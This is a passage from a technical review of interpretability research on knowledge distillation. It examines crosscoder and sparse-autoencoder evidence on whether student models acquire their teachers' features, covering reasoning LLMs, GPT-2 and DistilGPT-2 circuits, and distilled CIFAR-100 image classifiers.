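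The JustRL teacher also dominated none of the 32,768 latents, while Skywork dominated 42 and R1-Distill dominated 30. The student's average share of these latents was 0.19, the same as the starting model's, and no latent's share changed by more than 0.015. Yu and colleagues conclude that the teacher's own features did not transfer to the student.

However, these latents are not exclusive to the teacher in the sense used so far. If the starting model and the student each have a share of 0.19, the teacher has 0.62, so the student's decoder vector is still about 30% as long as the teacher's. Yu and colleagues' examples respond to film titles, religious texts, LaTeX markup, place names, web post dates and symbols in formulas. Most of these have little to do with mathematics problems, so the training put little pressure on the student to learn them. The fact that they stayed with the teacher is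 therefore weak evidence about whether a feature that the task needs would transfer to the student.

With the JustRL teacher, several of the latents that changed most were for words that steer a chain of reasoning. The table shows how often five of them fired on the same 3 million tokens.

| Latent fires most strongly on | Starting model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 4,085 | 2,644 | 2,713 |
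| "Wait", "wait" | 15,947 | 11,914 | 12,425 |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | 16,556 | 23,576 | 25,191 |
| "So", "Therefore" | 26,007 | 17,033 | 16,532 |
| "So", "Therefore" | 16,726 | 22,360 | 22,928 |

In every row the student ended up close to the teacher. All three models were given the same text, so the drop for "Wait" isn't simply due to the student writing the word less often. The student's and teacher's next-token predictions also differed most at words like these, where their KL divergence was three to three and a half times its average. The training signal was therefore strongest where these latents changed.

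Of the two latents for "So" and "Therefore", one fired 35% less and the other 34% more, and their combined firings fell by only 8%. They may represent different uses of these words, or the dictionary may have split one feature between two latents, with distillation shifting some firings from one to the other. The labels are also imprecise. On reasoning text, 86% of the first "Wait" latent's firings fall on such steering words, but only 18% do for the "So" latent that became rarer, with most of the rest on nearby tokens.

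### A warm-up before distillation

Developers often train the student briefly on text written by the teacher before they start on-policy distillation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simple-OPD*, studied what makes this warm-up work. Training on the teacher's own reasoning helped a lot, while training on reasoning by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, left the student about where it started. The teacher's wrong solutions helped nearly as much as its correct ones. The researchers think the warm-up teaches the student to reason in a way that suits the teacher, rather than teaching it correct answers.

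To test whether the warm-up supplies the new features that distillation doesn't, Yu and colleagues used a different pair of models. The student started as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning. For the warm-up, they trained the student for about two passes on 704 of the teacher's correct solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
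| Starting model | 9.7% | – |
| Distillation only | 17.6% | 30% |
| Warm-up only | 18.9% | 35% |
| Warm-up, then distillation | 22.0% | 46% |
| Teacher | 36.3% | – |

The crosscoders detected no features added by the warm-up either. In a crosscoder of the student before and after the warm-up, every latent had a relative decoder norm close to 0.5. In crosscoders of the student and the teacher, 24 latents leaned strongly toward the teacher (relative norm above 0.8) before the warm-up, and 25 did after it.

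Yu and colleagues then compared how the warm-up and distillation change firing rates. For each of 8,524 frequent latents, they took the logarithm of the ratio between its firing counts after and before training. This gives one list of changes for distillation, *o*, and one for the warm-up, *w*. The slope of the best straight line through the origin,

$$\beta=\frac{w\cdot o}{o\cdot o},$$

was 0.46, so the warm-up by itself moved the latents about half as far in distillation's direction as distillation did. When the researchers rotated the warm-up's change in activation to a random direction, the slope was −0.03.

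Both changes are measured from the same counts in the starting model, so an error in those counts would make the changes look more alike than they are. To check for this, the researchers measured the two changes on separate stretches of text. The slope was 0.39, compared with 0.46 when they measured both on one of these stretches, so shared errors explain only a small part of the agreement.

About 56% of the warm-up's change, measured by squared length, lay outside distillation's direction. This figure excludes one latent for a garbled character in web text, which the warm-up nearly stopped from firing. Much of the change outside that direction persisted through the later distillation. It involved reasoning style, mathematical notation and conversation format. For example, a latent for the end of the user's turn fired 20% more often after the warm-up but 2% less often after distillation alone.

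The changes in format suggest that the warm-up may have raised the student's score partly by teaching it to finish its answers properly, without improving its mathematics. The starting model had never learned to hold a conversation, and the tests counted an answer as wrong if it ran too long or its result couldn't be graded. Reporting how many answers failed for these reasons would show how much this matters.

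### Transplanting the warm-up's change

So far this is a correlation between firing rates and accuracy. To test whether the reweighting causes the improvement, Yu and colleagues added the warm-up's change to a student trained without the warm-up. At every token, they ran the starting model and the warmed-up student on the text so far, used the swap readout to find the difference in their latent activations, and decoded it into a direction. They added this direction to the middle layer of the directly distilled student without changing its weights. They also subtracted the change from the student that had gone through both stages.

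As a control, they shuffled the change among the latents, so that the same amounts went to the wrong directions.

| Student | Unmodified | With the change | With the shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only (change added) | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Warm-up, then distillation (change removed) | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

Each real intervention moved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in the expected direction, and the 95% intervals just exclude zero (0.5 to 6.0 and −5.3 to −0.4). The shuffled changes moved accuracy the opposite way, by amounts that could be due to chance. The specific latents therefore seem to matter, not just the size of the change.

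The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the tests contain only 100 problems, each answered eight times. When the researchers added the change, accuracy on AMC 2023, the easiest of the three competitions, rose from 37.8% to 45.6%, or about 25 more correct answers out of 320. The other two competitions together gained about one correct answer. Removing the change lowered accuracy on all three.

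The intervention also does more than turn existing features up or down by a fixed amount. It runs the warmed-up student alongside and recomputes the change at every token, so it passes on some of that model's reaction to the particular problem. A stricter test would scale each latent by a constant estimated once on other text. The intervention also transfers only what the dictionary captures, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the warm-up's change contributes. In the Gemma comparison, the part outside the dictionary contributed a good deal.

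### Could these tests have found a new feature?

The three main settings are a poor test of whether distillation can pass on features. With the R1-Distill teacher, the student changed little. The KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the starting model's was only 0.008, about a tenth of the 0.085 with JustRL. The student learned a lot from JustRL, but this teacher is a finetuned version of the starting model and dominated no latent, so it may have had no new features to pass on.

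The remaining teacher, Skywork, had some features of its own, and its student improved noticeably but closed only 26% of the gap. No setting had both a teacher with many distinct features and a student that learned most of what the teacher could do.

The starting model had also learned to reason from R1, so it probably already had any self-checking features it needed. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how far different kinds of training move a model's weights, relative to their size. DeepSeek's original distillation moved them by 11.9%, and on-policy distillation from JustRL moved them by 0.12%, about a hundred times less. If the student acquired any features from a teacher, it most likely got them from R1 during the earlier distillation.

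This objection does not apply to the Qwen3 experiment, because its starting model had not been through R1 distillation. That experiment also turned up no new features. It is the most informative of the four settings, although without the warm-up the student again closed less than a third of the gap.

The crosscoders may also be too coarse to detect a small new feature. BatchTopK still favours shared latents, and a latent for a student-only feature would improve the reconstruction of only one of the three models. Yu and colleagues also trained one crosscoder per comparison, with a single random seed and activations from one middle layer, so the data would not include a feature that arises in a later layer.

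Yu and colleagues' crosscoders explain about 81–82% of the variance in the students' activations, which leaves 18–19% unexplained. The student differs from its starting model by 7–12% of the activation's length, or about 0.5–1.4% when squared for comparison with variance. The whole effect of distillation is therefore less than a tenth of the unexplained variance. Even if all of it consisted of new features, a crosscoder limited to about 50 active latents per token might have lower error if those latents represented other parts of the activations.

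The researchers checked that the dictionary fits the models it is applied to. The swap readout reconstructs each student as well as the ordinary encoder does, to within 0.1 percentage points of variance. The Qwen3 crosscoder also reconstructs 75.6% of the variance in the warmed-up student, which was not used to train it, compared with 75.5% in the starting model. If the warm-up had worked mainly through features missing from the dictionary, the warmed-up student should have been reconstructed less well.

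The drop in explained variance depends on the size of the change. In this pair, distillation changed the activations by 11% of their length. If a warm-up had caused a similar-sized change consisting entirely of missing features, explained variance would have fallen by about one percentage point, which the check would probably have detected. If missing features made up a tenth of the change, the drop would have been about 0.1 points, less than the 0.5-point variation between versions of the student. The check therefore makes it unlikely that most of the change comes from new features, but it can't rule out a few.

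Planting a feature of known strength in a student and seeing whether the crosscoder finds it would measure this sensitivity directly.

### Evidence from repeated attempts

Yu and colleagues cite behavioural results that fit their conclusion. If distillation only reweights, it should make a student more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve new ones. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. In three mathematics pairs that Yu and colleagues also studied, distillation raised accuracy on a single attempt. But with 1,024 attempts, the students solved fewer problems than their starting models, by 7.9 percentage points for the Qwen3 pair, 4.0 for Skywork and 2.5 for JustRL.

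The pattern did not hold outside mathematics. In two pairs trained on programming and two trained on factual questions, the students stayed ahead by 7.2 to 17.8 points at the largest number of attempts. The student in a fourth mathematics pair also stayed ahead, by 4.3 points on average. Yu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their conclusion may not extend to distillation that teaches programming or facts.

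Still, even these gains don't prove that the students acquired new features. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Raising *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts from about 10% to 64%. Reweighting could produce this increase by making a rare line of reasoning less rare, so results from repeated attempts are only indirect evidence about features.

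### Why does supervised training seem to add features elsewhere?

Shi and colleagues found many latents that belonged mostly to a student trained on a larger model's written solutions. Yu and colleagues found no such latents from the warm-up, which is the same kind of training, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues (warm-up) |
|---|---|---|
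| Solutions written by | Qwen3-32B | the 4B teacher also used for distillation |
| Training examples | 47,000, one pass | 704, about two passes |
| Weights trained | all | a low-rank update |
| Crosscoder | L1 | BatchTopK |
| Latents specific to the student | many above 0.8 | none, all close to 0.5 |

The crosscoder's L1 loss must account for some but not all of the disagreement. This loss makes some shared latents look exclusive to one model, yet Shi and colleagues found few latents that looked exclusive when they used it on models trained with reinforcement learning.

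Yu and colleagues stress where the warm-up solutions come from. Their student imitates the same teacher it later learns from, on the same kind of problem, whereas Shi and colleagues used a separate, stronger model. The source could plausibly matter, since GPT-5.5's reasoning worked badly as a warm-up for Wu and colleagues. However, that result concerns accuracy, and a source that teaches the student little doesn't necessarily add more features.

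The amount of training is a simpler explanation. Counting repeats, Shi and colleagues' student saw about 34 times as many solutions as Yu and colleagues' did. The warm-up also used LoRA, a method that limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, here 32. Wu and colleagues recommend LoRA partly because it changes the student less. In their experiments, a warm-up that trained all the weights severely damaged the student's performance outside mathematics, and later distillation didn't repair the damage. Shi and colleagues also trained all the weights, and their 7B student showed similar damage.

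Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tried to separate these factors in a controlled experiment. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student, and varied the source of the training text (student or teacher), the direction of the KL divergence they minimised, and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average accuracy on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ it fell by 11.2–14.0 points, and the source of the text made little difference.

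This also matters for the comparison with on-policy distillation, because Yu and colleagues distilled at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while Shi and colleagues' supervised training used a rate 50 times higher. Some of the apparent contrast between a method that reweights features and one that adds them could come from the difference in learning rate. However, Piskorz and colleagues didn't examine features, and they compared a student's text with a teacher's rather than the text of two different teachers.

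One of their results does suggest that the distillation method affects what transfers. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and checked whether the student began to answer in Spanish. Nearly all the students did, except those trained on their own text with the reverse KL divergence, which mostly kept to English. The researchers suggest that the teacher still gives English a high probability when continuing the student's English text, so the student can keep the divergence low without switching. Yu and colleagues also trained the student on its own text with the reverse KL divergence, so their finding may not apply to other forms of on-policy distillation.

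The distances between the models follow the same pattern as the amount of training. Yu, Ma and colleagues compared supervised training and on-policy distillation from the same starting model, the 1.5B R1 student. With JustRL as the teacher, supervised training moved the weights by 0.72% and on-policy distillation by 0.12%. With DeepScaleR as the teacher, the figures were 0.83% and 0.05%. For the Qwen3 pair in the warm-up experiment, on-policy distillation moved the weights by only 0.04%.

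A small change in the right weights could add a feature, so distance doesn't measure how many features were gained. Yu, Ma and colleagues also rebuilt the DeepScaleR students using only the strongest 1% of the directions in which each weight matrix had changed, scaled up to the size of the original change. The on-policy student kept all its gains, while the supervised one fell below 2% on both tests. The gains from on-policy distillation therefore come from a few dominant directions, but these could hold either a new feature or a stronger version of an old one.

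The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Shi and colleagues' heavier training changed the student much more, and their L1 loss then exaggerated how much of the change was new. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on their students would test this.

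## GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2: reading a student through its teacher's dictionary

Instead of training a crosscoder, a researcher can run the student's activations through a sparse autoencoder already trained on the teacher, which takes less compute. The autoencoder's dictionary is not updated to fit the student. If a latent fires on the same tokens in both models, the researcher counts its feature as having survived distillation. The models must have the same width, because the encoder expects a fixed number of activations.

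In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tried this on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The student was DistilGPT-2, which Hugging Face distilled from that model. The teacher has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student has 6 layers and 82 million, but both have 768 activations per layer. The dictionaries, one for each of the teacher's layers, came from Joseph Bloom's post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

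The saving is modest for models this small. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), training a crosscoder took about 6 hours on a single GPU for two models and about 12 hours for three.

### What the survival score measures

Let $f_j$ be the activation that the teacher's dictionary computes for latent *j*. The latent's survival score is the correlation between its activations in the two models over the same tokens *x*:

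$$s_j=\mathrm{corr}_x\big(f_j(h^T(x)),\,f_j(h^S(x))\big)$$

Faumi and Sumanathilaka report an average correlation of 0.53 over all latents whose activations vary, but they don't report how the scores are distributed. We therefore can't conclude that 53% of the latents survived, because every latent could have a correlation of 0.53.

The result depends heavily on which layers are compared. Same-index matching pairs layers with the same number, counting from 0, while proportional matching pairs layers at a similar relative depth.

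| Matching | GPT-2 layer | DistilGPT-2 layer | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-index | 0 | 0 | 0.339 |
| Same-index | 3 | 3 | 0.169 |
| Same-index | 5 | 5 | 0.086 |
| Proportional | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Proportional | 6 | 3 | 0.527 |
| Proportional | 11 | 5 | 0.529 |

In the same-index comparison at layer 5, the dictionary's reconstruction error was also 34.9 times as large for the student as for the teacher. Layer 5 is the student's last layer but a middle layer of the teacher, so this difference is weak evidence of what distillation removed. When the researchers compared the two models' last layers instead, survival was six times higher.

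### Why the early layers look both identical and unrelated

The strangest number in the table is 0.0002, because the early layers are almost identical by another measure that Faumi and Sumanathilaka computed, centred kernel alignment (CKA). The earliest pair of layers scored 0.9998 out of 1. CKA measures how consistently texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

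Much of the disagreement comes from the layer pairing. The CKA score is for the student's layer 0 paired with the teacher's layer 0, while the survival score of 0.0002 is for the same student layer paired with the teacher's layer 1. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the near-zero survival to a real difference between the layers in this second pair rather than to the matching scheme. But the student layer scores 0.339 when they pair it with the teacher's layer 0, so the pairing does affect survival.

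The dictionaries make this mismatch worse. Bloom trained the layer-0 dictionary on activations from before the first layer, which contain only the token and its position, and the layer-1 dictionary on activations that include the first layer's output. The layer-1 activations are much larger, judging by the L1 loss, which grows with the total activation of the latents and rises from 4.6 at layer 0 to 41.0 at layer 1. If Faumi and Sumanathilaka also recorded the student's layer 0 before the first layer, they gave the layer-1 dictionary a kind of input it had never been trained on.

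A simple control would be to run GPT-2's own layer-0 activations through the layer-1 dictionary. If survival were near zero there too, distillation would not explain the result.

This still leaves a gap between a CKA of 0.9998 and a survival score of 0.339 for the matching pair. One reason may be that the researchers averaged the activations over each text before computing CKA, which hides differences between individual tokens. CKA also ignores any rotation or uniform rescaling of the activations, but a frozen dictionary is sensitive to both.

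Rescaling matters because a latent fires only when its input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a feature has strengths of 3, 4 and 6 on three tokens in the teacher. The latent's activations, which are the amounts above the threshold, are then 1, 2 and 4. If the student represents the feature half as strongly, the strengths are 1.5, 2 and 3 and the activations are 0, 0 and 1, so the latent fires on only one token even though the feature is present on all three.

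This could be lowering the scores in the later layers, where the student's latents fired only 51–55% as strongly as the teacher's on average. Hugging Face's 2019 training code for DistilBERT, a similar student of Google's BERT, includes an optional loss that aligns the direction of the student's final activations with the teacher's but not their length. If the company also used this loss for DistilGPT-2, the loss did not train the student to match the teacher's scale.

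The test texts were also unlike the dictionaries' training data. Bloom trained the dictionaries on 300 million tokens of web text, while Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested on 1,000 very simple short stories of 64 to 256 tokens each. The stories total at most 256,000 tokens, so a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens would fire at most two or three times, and a correlation based on so few firings is mostly noise.

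The changes in latent counts also suggest that the dictionaries were not working properly. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that, under same-index matching, the average number of active latents changed by −2,379 at layer 0, −1,493 at layer 3 and −7,178 at layer 5. In Bloom's post, the averages range from only 12 to 71 active latents per token, depending on the layer, which is too few for drops this large. If the reported changes are per token, thousands of latents must have fired at once in at least one of the models, perhaps because the activations were not prepared in the way the dictionaries require.

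Faumi and Sumanathilaka could check this by confirming that each dictionary reproduces Bloom's published figures on GPT-2 itself. Until someone does, none of the survival scores is strong evidence about the student's features.

### One ability lost and another kept

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested two abilities that earlier researchers had traced to particular attention heads in GPT-2. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and a circuit is a group of components that together perform a task.

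In indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in only 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student tends to choose the name that appears twice. The researchers suggest that it may favour names it has seen more often, but they did not test this.

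In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the last two digits should be above 32. GPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750, or 87.7% as much. In GPT-2, head 1 in layer 9 attends to the starting year. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 has nearly the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student has the teacher's mechanism in an earlier layer. They verified the attention pattern but not every step from reading the year to producing the answer.

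Both tasks depend on GPT-2's late layers, where average survival is about 0.53, so the survival score doesn't show that the student lost one ability and kept the other. An average over thousands of latents can hide the loss of the few that a task needs. Scoring only the latents that fire on each task's prompts might have been more informative, but the researchers measured survival only on the short stories.

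The alignment score in *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) has a similar problem. The paper matches each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 to the most similar one in DistilGPT-2 and compares how much each contributes to a task. The score was 0.945 for completing number sequences, which DistilGPT-2 can do, and 0.918 for indirect object identification, which it can't.

### Did the student move the head or start with it?

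The head in the student's layer 4 may have a simpler explanation than remapping. Hugging Face's code starts DistilBERT as a copy of layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 of its teacher. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi et al., 2021) describes the same selection. According to Hugging Face's *Distil* (2020), the company also applied the DistilBERT method to GPT-2. If it copied the same layers, head 1 in the student's layer 4 began distillation as a copy of head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9.

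The heads that Haskins and Adams matched between the two models fit this explanation well. In the table, "9.1" means layer 9, head 1.

| Function | GPT-2 head | Matched DistilGPT-2 head | GPT-2 head copied to that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers in a sequence | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Attends to the previous token | 4.11 | 2.11 | 4.11 |
| Moves numbers to the final token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 7.11 |
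| Finds the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Finds an earlier use of a name | 5.5 | 3.10 | 7.10 |
| Copies the correct name | 9.9 | 5.2 | 11.2 |

The first four matches are exactly the ones copying would produce. In the last two rows, the copied head differs from the GPT-2 head listed, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka give both the same function. A seventh match, for repeated tokens, pairs head 0.1 with head 0.5 and doesn't follow the pattern. The matches in BERT and DistilBERT don't follow it either, even though the copying is documented there, so the table is suggestive but not conclusive.

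If Hugging Face did copy these layers, the student started as GPT-2 with half its layers removed, so anything it lacks may have disappeared before distillation rather than during it. Haskins and Adams found that the student had discarded a head in layer 1 that detects repeated items and an MLP in layer 8 that pushed GPT-2 toward repeating the last number, but neither layer would have been copied. They also found that one student MLP resembles the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10, and concluded that distillation merged them. If the layers were copied, the student started with the layer 9 MLP, which then learned to do some of what the missing layer 10 MLP did.

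Copying layers from the teacher also complicates the explanation for the lost ability. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit into the student's six layers, and that indirect object identification fails because the student has no layers 9–11. But they list five heads as copying the correct name, and three of these (9.6, 9.9 and 11.2) would have been in the student from the start.

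The order of the steps may be a better explanation. In GPT-2, some heads detect that a name has occurred before, and heads in later layers use this to shift attention away from it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list five heads that find an earlier use of a name, and only the two from layer 7 would have been copied into DistilGPT-2. The surviving heads that depend on their output would be in the same layer, and heads in the same layer can't pass results to each other.

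A researcher could separate the effects of copying and distillation by running the same tests on GPT-2 cut down to those six layers. It would also help to test a model that Li and colleagues trained from the same starting weights without a teacher, using half of the web text used for DistilGPT-2. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 46.9 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT-2. If this model can also do the greater-than task, the teacher's probabilities were not needed to preserve that ability.

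### Greater reliance on fewer components

Haskins and Adams also measured how much each model depends on individual heads when completing a number sequence hidden among other words. They ablated a head by replacing its output with an average from scrambled sequences. Then they measured the drop in the model's raw score for the correct next number minus its raw score for the last number given. The table shows this drop as a percentage, with raw score points in parentheses.

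| Ablated head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 27.8% (1.7) | no counterpart |
| Detects numbers | 33.2% (2.0) | 87.7% (3.3) |
| Moves numbers to the final token | 41.6% (2.5) | 72.8% (2.7) |
| Finds the next number | 34.9% (2.1) | 77.6% (2.9) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student has fewer backup components and is therefore more fragile. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the student's preference for the correct number was weaker to begin with (3.75 points, compared with 6.11 for GPT-2). Measured in points, the student still loses more in every row, though only slightly more for the head that moves numbers.

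The pattern held when they ablated every head and MLP in turn. The average drop rose from 3.1% in GPT-2 to 12.2% in DistilGPT-2, from 6.3% in BERT to 16.9% in DistilBERT, and from 0.8% in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.2% in Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made from it. All three students have half as many layers as their teachers, so the average would double even if teacher and student relied equally on the same few components. After halving the students' averages to correct for this, they are about 2.0, 1.3 and 1.3 times their teachers'.

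This matters for crosscoder studies that use ablation. If removing a latent harms the student more than the teacher, the student may use the feature more, or it may have less redundancy to compensate for the loss.

### What a frozen dictionary misses

A teacher's dictionary has no latent for a feature that only the student learned. The feature ends up in the reconstruction error or weakly activates latents that represent something else. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge this limitation and suggest training dictionaries on the student. This would reveal the student's own features, but researchers would then have to match the student's latents to the teacher's.

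A frozen dictionary also makes a feature look lost if the student keeps it in a different direction or layer. If the student's direction is at 60 degrees to the teacher's, the encoder picks up only half of the feature's strength, and at 90 degrees it picks up nothing. The head that finds the next number, for example, adds to the activations in layer 9 of GPT-2 but in layer 4 of the student. A dictionary for GPT-2's layer 4 would probably have no latent for what this head adds.

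One could correct for a change of direction by fitting a linear map from the student's activations to the teacher's and applying the dictionary to the result. But the map might build a teacher feature from information that the student never combines itself, so the feature would wrongly count as kept.

These problems are less serious when the two models are similar. Yu and colleagues could apply their crosscoder to a checkpoint it hadn't been trained on without losing accuracy, but that checkpoint had changed very little. DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as its teacher and had a long training run.

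### A crosscoder over all the layers

A crosscoder trained on every layer of both models would not need the layers to be matched in advance. Lindsey and colleagues took this approach with ten layers from each of three model sizes. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, each latent would have 18 decoder vectors and a single activation:

$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{11}e_j^{T,l}\cdot h^{T,l}(x)+\sum_{l=0}^{5}e_j^{S,l}\cdot h^{S,l}(x)+b_j\Big)$$

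Here *l* is the layer. One latent could represent a feature found in GPT-2's layers 9–11 and the student's layers 4–5, with long decoder vectors in those five layers and short ones elsewhere. The vectors could point in different directions, so a moved or rotated feature would still count as shared. A feature that is new in the student could have a latent with long vectors only in the student's layers.

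The relative decoder norm would need adjusting because GPT-2 has twice as many layers as DistilGPT-2. If a feature had decoder vectors of length 1 in all 18 layers, the student's share of the total length would be 6/18 (0.33), and the feature would seem to belong more to the teacher. Comparing the longest vector in each model would give 0.5.

The activations would also need rescaling. Jiralerspong and Bricken scale each model's activations to the same typical length so both contribute equally to the crosscoder's training. GPT-2's activations grow from layer to layer, so each layer would need its own scale, or the late layers would dominate the reconstruction error.

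A crosscoder might also need several latents for one feature, because each latent has a single activation for all layers, and some of those latents could look exclusive to one model. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multilayer SAEs* describes a dictionary trained on all the layers of one model, whose latents can activate separately at each layer. On any one token, a latent tended to be active at only one layer. A crosscoder would need the extra latents if that layer varies from token to token.

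A brief search turned up no crosscoder trained on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Haskins and Adams suggest adding crosscoders to their method in future work. Such a study should include a third model, GPT-2 cut down to the six layers that were copied into DistilGPT-2. Without it, a latent exclusive to the teacher could represent either a feature that distillation removed or one lost when the other layers were dropped.

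## Image classifiers: a distilled student beside a copy trained alone

A student may resemble its teacher partly because both were trained on the same data. Measuring how much the shared data contributes requires comparing the student's features with those of a network that has the same architecture and was trained on the same data without the teacher. None of the language-model studies described so far made this comparison.

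*What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares distilled image classifiers with copies trained without a teacher. Kang and Kim trained 20 networks of each of three kinds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teachers were ResNet-152s, which have 152 layers. The students were ResNet-18s that learned mostly from a teacher's probabilities, softened at a temperature of 2, and partly from the correct labels. The baselines were ResNet-18s that learned from the labels alone.

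### The interaction tensor

Kang and Kim used the interaction tensor to describe all 60 networks with the same list of features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) introduced the tensor in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. Building it takes three steps.

The researchers run the same images through every network and record the activations in the last hidden layer. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction in which each network's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They keep the first 50 components from each network, or 3,000 in total.

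Next they look for components that behave alike in different networks. Let $v_{i,a}(x)$ be the value of component *a* of network *i* on image *x*, with mean $\mu_{i,a}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{i,a}$ over the images. The correlation between this component and component *b* of network *j* is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(v_{i,a}(x)-\mu_{i,a})(v_{j,b}(x)-\mu_{j,b})\big]}{\sigma_{i,a}\,\sigma_{j,b}}$$

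Components whose correlation is strong enough go into the same cluster, and each cluster counts as one feature. The sign of the correlation is ignored because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Since the correlation is computed across images, the networks can have different widths.

Finally, two thresholds determine the entry $\Omega_{m,n,t}$, which is 1 if network *m* has feature *t* and the feature is strong enough on image *n*, and 0 otherwise. Jiang and colleagues set both thresholds at the 90th percentile, so only the top tenth of correlations and of component values pass. Kang and Kim don't report their thresholds.

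These features are clustered components rather than sparse latents. Every network has 50, even before training, and they must be orthogonal, so the method can't represent features in superposition. Jiang and colleagues found that individual features did not correspond to particular classes and could mix several concepts.

Principal components can also differ between networks that represent the same features. If two uncorrelated features have equal variance in both networks, the analysis might return them separately in one network and as their sum and difference in the other. The sum has a correlation of 0.71 with each original feature, so a strict threshold would count it as a new feature.

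### What the untaught copies share with the teachers

Kang and Kim counted the features that each pair of groups has in common.

| Groups compared | Shared features |
|---|---|
| Students and teachers | 170 |
| Baselines and students | 132 |
| Baselines and teachers | 96 |

The students share 170 features with their teachers, and the baselines share 96 with those same teachers despite never learning from them. Without the baselines, all 170 would count as acquired in the earlier table of kept and dropped features. Teaching would explain almost none of the students' overlap if the baselines had shared 165 features with the teachers, and nearly all of it if they had shared 10, so the students' count alone can't show how much teaching contributed.

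At most 96 of the 170 features shared by students and teachers can also occur in the baselines, so at least 74 are missing from the baselines. These are the best candidates for features the students learned from the teachers. At least 36 of the 132 features shared by baselines and students are missing from the teachers, so the students also kept some of what a ResNet-18 learns when trained alone.

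A feature belongs to a group if any of the group's 20 networks has it, which makes the counts higher than a stricter rule would. Kang and Kim also don't report how much the overlaps would vary by chance. They could estimate this by repeatedly dividing the 40 ResNet-18s at random into two groups of 20 and checking how often the groups' overlaps with the teachers differ by 74 or more.

A classifier computes its class scores from the last hidden layer in a single linear step, so training a student to match the teacher's probabilities directly pushes this layer to vary in the same way as the teacher's. The extra overlap in this layer may be weak evidence of overlap in earlier layers, where the two networks could still work quite differently.

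### Fewer features, or more similar students?

Students used about 60 features per image and teachers about 59, while baselines used about 71. The baselines also had many features that appeared in only a few images, while the students' distribution closely matched the teachers'. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation prunes rare, image-specific features and leaves the student with a small set that it reuses often.

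However, these figures include every feature that at least one of the 20 networks uses on an image. A single network has only 50 components, so it can't use 71 features by itself. Suppose each network uses five features on a given image. If all 20 use the same five, the group's count is 5, but if no two networks share any, it is 100. So the students' lower count could mean that they are more alike, not that each uses fewer features.

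The same applies to the total number of features. Every network contributes 50 components, so one group can have fewer features than another only if its components fall into fewer clusters. Students may well resemble each other more than baselines do, because a teacher's probabilities are more detailed targets than labels. Counting the features each network uses on an image and averaging over networks would show whether individual students use fewer.

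Pooling makes the overlap result more convincing, though. Kang and Kim report that the baselines have more features in total than the students, so they have more chances to match a teacher's feature by accident, yet the baselines match fewer of the teacher's features.

A further experiment tested whether a network needs a teacher to change in this way. A ResNet-18 learns partly from a record of its own errors, a method Kang and Kim call confusion distillation. If it often mistakes beavers for otters, the target for a beaver picture gives some probability to "otter". With the correct class left out, this record has a correlation of about 0.85 with the teacher's average probabilities for each class.

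Confusion distillation reduced the number of features from 336 to 330 and raised the average number of images on which a feature appears from 2,724 to 3,021. Kang and Kim see this as the same effect as ordinary distillation, which would mean that softer targets can produce it without a teacher, but a drop of six features is very small. They also write that these networks use fewer features per image, but the averages imply the opposite. Multiplying the number of features by the average number of images per feature gives about 997,000 appearances, compared with 915,000 for the baselines, or 9% more.

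They don't report how many features these networks share with the teachers. If the number were close to 170, the teacher would mainly be passing on which classes look alike, and a network can also learn that from the data.

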